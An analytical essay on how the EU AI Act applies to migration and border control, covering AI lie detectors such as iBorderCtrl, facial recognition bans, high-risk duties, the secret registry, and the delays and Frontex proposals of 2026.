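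Psychologists have good reasons to doubt that the face contains the information needed to detect lies or emotions. *I Told You So!*, a paper on people's beliefs about lying, cites a meta-analysis of 158 possible cues to deception. Nearly 75% had no relation to deception, and most of the rest were weak. The paper also puts human accuracy at detecting lies at about 54%. Techdirt's *Europe's Latest Border Security Efforts Combines Junk Science With Lie Detectors* quotes a scientific review which found that facial expressions vary a great deal with context, and concluded that reading emotions from the face alone is "at best incomplete" and may have no validity at all.

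Minkin and Brandner (2024), in *Borderline decisions?*, argue that a disputed theory behind a lie detector would not matter much if the system were accurate enough. They think it should at least beat trained officers, and cite a study in which trained parole officers reached 76.7% accuracy, slightly above Silent Talker. Comparing accuracy across such different experiments is unreliable, but the developers never ran the obvious test of their system against border guards.

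Newer systems still have trouble with unfamiliar people and settings. In *SVC 2026*, Zhu, Niu and colleagues (2026) report on a contest in which 18 teams built systems to detect lies from video and sound. The contest focused on how well the systems worked on new datasets. The winners measured facial movements, described them in text and gave the descriptions to a language model, scoring 71.35%. The next two teams scored about 57%, and their other scores suggest that their systems gave nearly every clip the same label.

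Part of the problem with AI lie detection is the data. In *DecepGPT*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) released what they describe as the largest lie-detection dataset from outside a laboratory, 1,695 clips from a television game show in which contestants pretend to have someone else's job. The clips last under four seconds on average, and 93% come from the American and German editions. These contestants are in a very different situation from an exhausted Afghan at a Greek border post.

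Detecting lies from words looks more promising. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026), a review of 25 years of research, puts the average accuracy of language-based models at 74.4%, better than unaided human judgement. But over 40% of the studies used fake reviews, 82% of the datasets were in English, and researchers tested fewer than a quarter of the models on new data. The average has stayed close to earlier estimates despite better technology.

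The coalition's word is a bit too strong for the whole field, since some machines beat people in some experiments. But it fairly describes how iBorderCtrl reached the border, after one small experiment and without independent validation. According to Patrick Breyer's *iBorderCtrl*, the Commission claimed in 2019 that independent experts had confirmed the project's scientific assumptions, but the EU refused to release their evaluation. In court, the research agency said that a project can receive EU funding even if its methods are not scientifically recognised.

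That may be defensible for basic research, but it is a poor standard for tests on real travellers. In a University of Würzburg press release, the psychologists Kristina Suchotzki and Matthias Gamer warn that the polygraph has been very hard to get rid of, despite growing evidence against it.

### The emotion recognition ban leaves out borders

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban emotion recognition in four areas: law enforcement, border management, workplaces and education. After negotiations with governments, the ban covered only workplaces and education. The final version, Article 5(1)(f), also exempts medical and safety uses. The coalition complained in its March 2024 statement, published by Access Now, that the ban leaves out "documented cases of AI lie detectors at borders".

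This gap looks odd given lawmakers' own reasons for the ban. In Recital 44, they cite the imbalance of power at work and in education, and serious concerns about the scientific basis of emotion recognition, partly because expressions differ between cultures. Both reasons apply at least as strongly to an asylum seeker in front of a border guard. A lie detector that doesn't work provides no security, which weakens the argument governments could make that security matters more at a border than in an office.

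The Act instead lists "polygraphs or similar tools" as high-risk in point 7(a) of Annex III. The European Commission's draft guidance applies this category to software that gives a border guard a "credibility indicator" during an interview, or that analyses a visa applicant's voice at a consulate. The Commission justifies the classification by citing "documented risks of inaccuracy and bias". It also warns that officials may rely too heavily on the result even when they make the final decision, which weakens the developers' main defence.

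The Commission says that a tool which mistakes stress or cultural habits for deception is not prohibited for that reason alone, but its provider would have to demonstrate an appropriate level of accuracy. A tool that analyses faces probably also counts as emotion recognition under point 1 of the annex, because the Act's definition includes inferring intentions. In the Commission's view, it would then need an outside assessment. If assessors had demanded realistic tests on the people the system was meant for, iBorderCtrl would have had little evidence to give them.

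The coalition also wanted to ban biometric categorisation, which sorts people into groups by their physical features, and it got part of what it asked for. Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that use biometric data to deduce a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation, with no general exception for borders. But the list does not include nationality, so a system that estimates where an asylum seeker comes from may well be legal.

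### Identifying people at a distance

Border authorities use facial recognition for two tasks. In one-to-one verification, a passport gate compares a traveller's face with the photo in their passport. In one-to-many identification, software compares a face with a database to find out whose it is. Remote biometric identification (RBI) is one-to-many identification without the person's active involvement, typically at a distance. For example, a camera above a road might compare the face of everyone who passes with a police watchlist.

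One-to-many identification is much more prone to false matches. Suppose software wrongly matches two strangers once in 100,000 comparisons. A passport gate makes one comparison per traveller, so mistakes are rare. A camera that searches a database of a million faces would produce about ten false matches for every passer-by. Operators can require a closer match, but then the camera will miss more of the people they are looking for.

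Access Now's statement warns of a "dystopian scenario" in which authorities scan border areas to deter people and stop them from seeking asylum. It says this would lead to people being sent back to danger, in breach of non-refoulement, but offers no evidence that facial recognition has had this effect. Facial recognition can identify only people whose faces are already on file, and many people who reach the EU for the first time are in no European database. The threat is more realistic for people who have already claimed asylum in another member state or been deported before.

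Governments say biometric identification helps border guards find terrorism suspects, wanted criminals and missing children, and identify people who arrive without documents or with somebody else's. These are real problems, but officials can deal with most of them at a crossing point, where people stand in front of a camera and give their fingerprints. Remote identification mainly adds the ability to identify people who have not come forward.

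The largest recent deployment is the Entry/Exit System, which border guards began using at crossing points in October 2025 to record the faces and fingerprints of non-EU visitors on short stays. Its legal basis, Regulation (EU) 2017/2226, allows one-to-many searches, for instance to find out whether a traveller has registered under another name. These searches are not remote biometric identification, because the traveller takes part. But the system creates a very large collection of faces, and a 2024 reform adds facial images of asylum seekers to Eurodac. A government that wanted to identify people remotely would need changes to the rules on access to these databases more than it would need new technology.

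Greece has much of the surveillance equipment that remote biometric identification (RBI) would also need. Pulitzer Center's *Greece, a Testing Ground for Smart Surveillance Technologies* describes an EU-funded "AI-ready smart-border regime" being tested there. That is not evidence of RBI, since a camera can detect a person without identifying them.

### Where the ban on live facial recognition applies

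Article 5(1)(h) bans RBI only when it is used in real time for law enforcement in publicly accessible places. Police may still use it to search for particular victims of abduction or trafficking and for missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must allow this, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance.

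The third condition removes most official border checks from the ban. According to the European Commission, a border crossing point is not a publicly accessible space, while the street leading to it or a nearby forest normally is. An airport's common areas are publicly accessible, but its passport control area is not. Police could therefore scan the faces of everyone in the passport queue, subject to the high-risk rules, but would need one of the exceptions to do the same in the departure hall.

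The ban's geographic scope helps the coalition because it can cover the forest, where people cross irregularly and where scanning would come closest to the scenario in the 2022 statement. But the ban applies there only if the scanning is for law enforcement, which under the Act means dealing with crime or threats to public security.

In Germany and Italy, irregular entry is a crime, so police who use live facial recognition to scan a forest for people entering irregularly are enforcing criminal law. The ban on using it for law enforcement would apply, because irregular entry is not on the list of serious crimes that qualify for an exception. Where irregular entry is only an administrative matter, border guards could argue that the same scan is not law enforcement and that the ban does not apply. People on the move may therefore be better protected from live facial recognition in countries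 where irregular entry is a crime.

Police can also avoid the ban by recording video and searching it later, a use the Act classes as high-risk. A short delay is not enough, because the Act's definition of "real-time" includes short delays.

The coalition's demand also covered detention facilities and the area around them. The inside of a facility probably doesn't count as publicly accessible, since Recital 19 excludes prisons. The pavement outside is normally public, so the ban could protect undocumented relatives who come to visit, but only if the police are scanning live and for law enforcement.

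## High-risk duties and transparency for other migration uses

Because the AI Act's bans rarely apply to migration control, most of the protection it offers there comes from its rules for high-risk systems. The coalition wanted these rules to cover border surveillance and biometric identity checks, and it wanted every use of AI in migration to be made public. It largely got the coverage it wanted, although it said otherwise when the Act passed, but it got little of the transparency.

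### What the maker and the authority must do

If a drone's software spots people near a border and alerts a patrol, its maker must look for ways it could cause harm, test it on data that match the conditions of use, and document how it works before selling it. The maker must also build in automatic logs, tell buyers how accurate the software is, and design it so that a person can overrule it. The border authority must follow the instructions, put trained staff in charge of oversight, keep the logs for at least six months, and stop using the system if it finds a serious risk.

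As an extra safeguard, two people must separately confirm a remote biometric identification match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this rule for migration and border control if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. A small border post may struggle to find a second officer at night, but a false match there can still lead to someone being detained.

These duties mostly concern whether a system works properly. A drone that reliably finds people in the dark could meet all of them even if the patrol then broke other laws by forcing those people back across the border. Penalties may also be weak, because each member state decides whether supervisors can fine its public authorities.

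### Drones, towers and fingerprint scanners

In its March 2024 statement, published by Access Now, the coalition complained that the high-risk list leaves out "biometric identification systems, fingerprint scanners, or forecasting tools". It was right about forecasting but mostly wrong about the other two, because point 7(d) of Annex III covers AI for detecting, recognising or identifying people in migration, asylum and border control, except for verifying travel documents.

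Under the European Commission's draft guidance, a system can be high-risk whatever type of sensor it uses and wherever the sensor is. Live facial recognition at a border crossing is high-risk. So are towers, drones and satellite services that flag people for a patrol to pursue, even if the software never identifies them. Maritime surveillance that cues an interception on the high seas is also high-risk, as are sensors that find people hiding in vehicles. In a detention centre, software that tracks individuals and alerts staff is high-risk, but software that only detects a crowd surge is not.

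A fingerprint scanner should fall under point 7(d) if it searches a database to identify someone and its matching software counts as AI. It stays off the list if it only checks a traveller's fingerprint against the one stored in their passport. The coalition's complaint therefore holds for verification and for scanners without AI. A thermal camera that only displays images for a guard to watch is also outside the Act.

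Systems used only for rescue are not high-risk if their alerts go to rescue coordinators and do not prompt border-control action. Greece's coastguard handles both rescue and border control, so its systems would normally count as border control.

Under the exception for travel documents, software that spots a forged passport at a border gate is not high-risk, but the same software is high-risk when an official uses it to examine a visa or asylum application. It then falls under point 7(c), which covers AI that helps officials decide on applications. That point also includes tools that infer an applicant's region of origin from their speech, or use data from their phone to check their account of the journey.

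### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a listed system that does not materially influence a decision. The system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions, or prepare material for an assessment. The provider makes this judgement itself, but must document its reasons and register the system.

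In the European Commission's examples, software that transcribes an asylum interview can use the exemption. So can software that highlights word-for-word differences between two of the applicant's statements, but not if it labels a difference as a credibility problem. This is a reasonable place to draw the line, although an official who sees a highlighted difference may well treat it as a credibility problem even without the label.

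Another example, software that extracts location data from a phone, is harder to accept as "preparatory". It could qualify if it presents all the data without favouring any of it, but a record of where an applicant has been could lead to the rejection of their claim, however neutrally the software presents it.

Systems that profile people can never use the exemption, because it is for software that leaves the judgement to an official, and a profile is already a judgement about the person. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their behaviour, reliability or movements. Scoring a shipment of goods is not profiling, and merely sorting people by age or sex need not be.

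As with risk scores, a provider can't qualify for an exemption by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts. The Commission also applies this rule to AI agents that pass work to each other.

### Impact assessments without publication

The coalition wanted authorities to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using a high-risk system, and to publish it. Lawmakers accepted the first demand. Under the European Commission's text of Article 27, public bodies must complete the assessment before they deploy the system, describing how they will use it, whom it will affect, what harm it could do and how they will respond if something goes wrong.

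The authority sends the results to its supervisor but doesn't have to publish them. Other public bodies, such as welfare offices, must at least enter a summary in the EU's database of high-risk systems. Statewatch's *Annex II*, an annotated copy of the registration form, shows the summary among the fields that migration authorities leave out.

The Act also does not require an authority to abandon a system if the assessment finds serious risks. An authority has little reason to look hard for problems when it assesses its own project and knows that the public will never read the result. The AI Omnibus reduces the work by letting authorities reuse parts of their data protection assessments, but these may contain little about whether people can still reach an asylum procedure.

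### A register that the public cannot read

The coalition's broadest transparency demand was a public register of every use of AI in migration, whether high-risk or not. The Act creates a mostly public register of high-risk systems. But under the European Commission's text of *Article 49*, migration, asylum and border systems go into a "secure non-public section" that only the Commission and the national supervisors for these areas can access.

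Even this section contains fairly little information. Providers enter their name, the product's name, its purpose, its status and the countries where it is available. They leave out the description of its data and logic that other providers must give.

The entry is even shorter for systems that use the exemption for minor tasks. Migration providers never had to register which exemption they relied on, and the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also deleted the field for countries. A supervisor could therefore learn from the register that an exempt system exists, but not why it is exempt or where it is used. The supervisor would have to request the provider's assessment to learn the reasons for the exemption.

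The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the AI that Frontex and other EU bodies use, but Article 49, read literally, lets only the Commission and national authorities see the non-public section, which excludes the supervisor. This may be a drafting mistake, and the supervisor can still ask Frontex directly.

During the negotiations, governments justified the special treatment of law enforcement by citing the need to protect confidential operational data. The concern is reasonable, since a smuggler who knows a tower's range or what a drone tends to miss can plan a route to avoid detection. Information withheld from the public is still available to the national supervisors, which are usually independent data protection authorities.

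But this justifies withholding only technical details, and the register already omits most of those. A smuggler would gain little from learning which brand of surveillance software a country uses, and border authorities often reveal this anyway when they invite bids for contracts.

The coalition replies that people cannot contest a system they don't know about. In its March 2024 statement, it said secrecy would make it "impossible" for affected people, civil society and journalists to know where authorities use AI. A case in Greece shows that this claim is too strong. In 2022 the digital-rights group Homo Digitalis, a coalition member, and several partners complained about Centaur and Hyperion, two surveillance and access-control systems in Greek refugee camps. In 2024 the Greek data protection authority fined the migration ministry €175,000, partly over inadequate impact assessments.

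The case still supports the coalition's wider point. The complaint succeeded because outsiders had found out about the systems, and without a public register, finding out depends on leaks, tender notices and persistent journalists.

### Explanations and complaints

The coalition did somewhat better on individual rights. Authorities must tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make a decision about them, with special rules for law enforcement. Article 86 gives the person a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and EU or national law can restrict it.

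This could help someone who is refused a visa after a risk score sent their application for extra checks. It will do much less for someone a drone has spotted. If a patrol turns a boat around, there is usually no written decision to explain, and the people on board may not know that software was involved or which authority used it.

Article 85 allows anyone who suspects a breach of the Act to complain to the supervisor. Organisations can complain in their own name, so a group like Homo Digitalis would not need to find an affected migrant willing to come forward. But the supervisor only has to take the complaint into account, and the Act provides no compensation. Parliament voted in June 2023 for a right to challenge the supervisor in court, but lost it in negotiations with governments. Complainants must rely on remedies in other laws.

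### The national security exemption

These rules don't apply to AI that authorities use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, according to Article 2(3) as recorded in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws. The coalition called this a "blanket exemption" that governments could in theory use for any migration matter.

The word "exclusively" narrows the national security exemption. If border guards also use a system for ordinary migration control, the Act applies. In a 2020 case about telephone and internet data, the EU's Court of Justice also held that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security.

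Still, governments increasingly describe migration as a security threat. Poland suspended the right to claim asylum at its border with Belarus in 2025, on the grounds that Belarus was using migrants as a weapon. A government that takes this view could decide for itself that a surveillance system is exempt and leave it out of the register. A court could overrule the government, but only if somebody discovered the system and sued.

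### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties for systems on the Annex III list were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. Older systems have longer:

| AI system | Date by which it must comply |
|---|---|
| New system first sold or used from 2 December 2027 | Before sale or use |
| Older system whose design changes significantly from that date | When the design changes |
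| Older system intended for public authorities, with no such change | 2 August 2030 |
| Part of a large-scale EU database, in service before 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |

The third row is more lenient than it looks because, under the recitals of the amending law from the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, the rule depends on when the first unit of a model went on sale. If a company sells one surveillance tower in November 2027, border forces can keep buying identical towers, and the duties will not apply until August 2030.

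The 2030 deadline for components of the EU databases comes from the original Act, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* limits it to components that enter service before 2 August 2027. The coalition criticised the deadline, but it is an improvement on the 2021 proposal, which could have exempted such components indefinitely. It does give agencies a reason to deploy early, because an agency that switches on a new component in July 2027 has over three years to comply, while one that waits until January 2028 has to comply at once. The bans in Article 5 apply to both old and new systems.

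The Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk AI. The articles on registration, complaints and explanations have formally applied since August 2026, but they have little effect on high-risk systems yet because the rules that define those systems are in the postponed sections. People can already complain about prohibited practices.

The Commission proposed the delay because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, as were many of the national authorities that would supervise them. Lawmakers repeated both reasons in the recitals, adding that going ahead on schedule would have raised costs unjustifiably. Civil society groups saw the delay as part of a broader retreat. In November 2025, more than 120 organisations and trade unions opposed the Commission's wider package of digital reforms, calling it the biggest rollback of digital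 fundamental rights in EU history.

The Commission's reasons are fairly convincing for makers, who would otherwise have to guess what counts as adequate accuracy or testing. They are weaker for authorities that use the systems, because a border force doesn't need a technical standard to write down whom its drones will affect. Lawmakers could therefore have kept the original date for impact assessments.

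### What migration law permits

The European Commission notes in its guidance that point 7 of Annex III lists migration systems only "in so far as their use is permitted" under other EU or national law. A court can therefore still find a listed system illegal, but lawmakers can allow new uses by changing migration law without amending the AI Act. One recently approved law and one recent proposal show how much this matters.

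Parliament approved the Return Regulation, which governs deportations, on 17 June 2026. The Commission proposed it in 2025 to make returns faster and more effective, because only about one in five people ordered to leave the EU did so. In *What you need to know about the EU’s new digital deportation regime* (2026), a guest article published by EDRi, the coalition says the regulation lets national authorities search homes and other premises, seize phones, and, as a last resort, take fingerprints by force. The coalition considers these powers disproportionate and points out that a German court has ruled against routine searches of asylum seekers' phones.

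Authorities can seize a phone without using AI, but they may then use AI to analyse its contents. If they use it to work out a person's nationality so that they can deport them, point 7(c) would probably not apply, because the system isn't helping to examine an asylum, visa or residence application. Point 7(d) might apply if a court accepts that establishing someone's nationality is part of identifying them. If neither point applies, the Return Regulation would still permit the search, but the AI Act would impose few duties in relation to the software.

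The second law is still a proposal. The Brussels Times' *EU border control* (2026) reports that on 27 October 2026 the Commission published plans to make Frontex the EU's "central actor" for border protection and returns. Magnus Brunner, the migration commissioner, said the agency could deploy a reaction force within 24 hours and spot risks before they became crises. Frontex's standing corps would grow to 30,000 officers, including a reserve of 17,000, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposes major Frontex overhaul with bigger force, expanded powers* (2026). The agency could also buy digital and AI-enabled equipment jointly with member states.

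In EDRi's *EU transforms Frontex into a high-tech deportation command centre* (2026), the coalition objects to a budget of nearly €12 billion for 2028 to 2034, almost double the current one, and to plans for Frontex to predict how many deportations member states will need to carry out. It also warns that Frontex could use its powers to combine facial images from border surveillance with facial recognition, but it offers no evidence that the agency plans to do so.

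The coalition's objection to social media monitoring has a firmer basis. A new Frontex centre would search platforms for suspicious behaviour and trends in people's movements, and feed aggregated results into the agency's risk analysis. If nobody can identify individuals from those results, the system would stay off the high-risk list for the same reason as migration forecasts. In 2019, the European Data Protection Supervisor stopped the EU's asylum agency from monitoring social media in a similar way because the monitoring had no legal basis, but the new regulation would give Frontex one.
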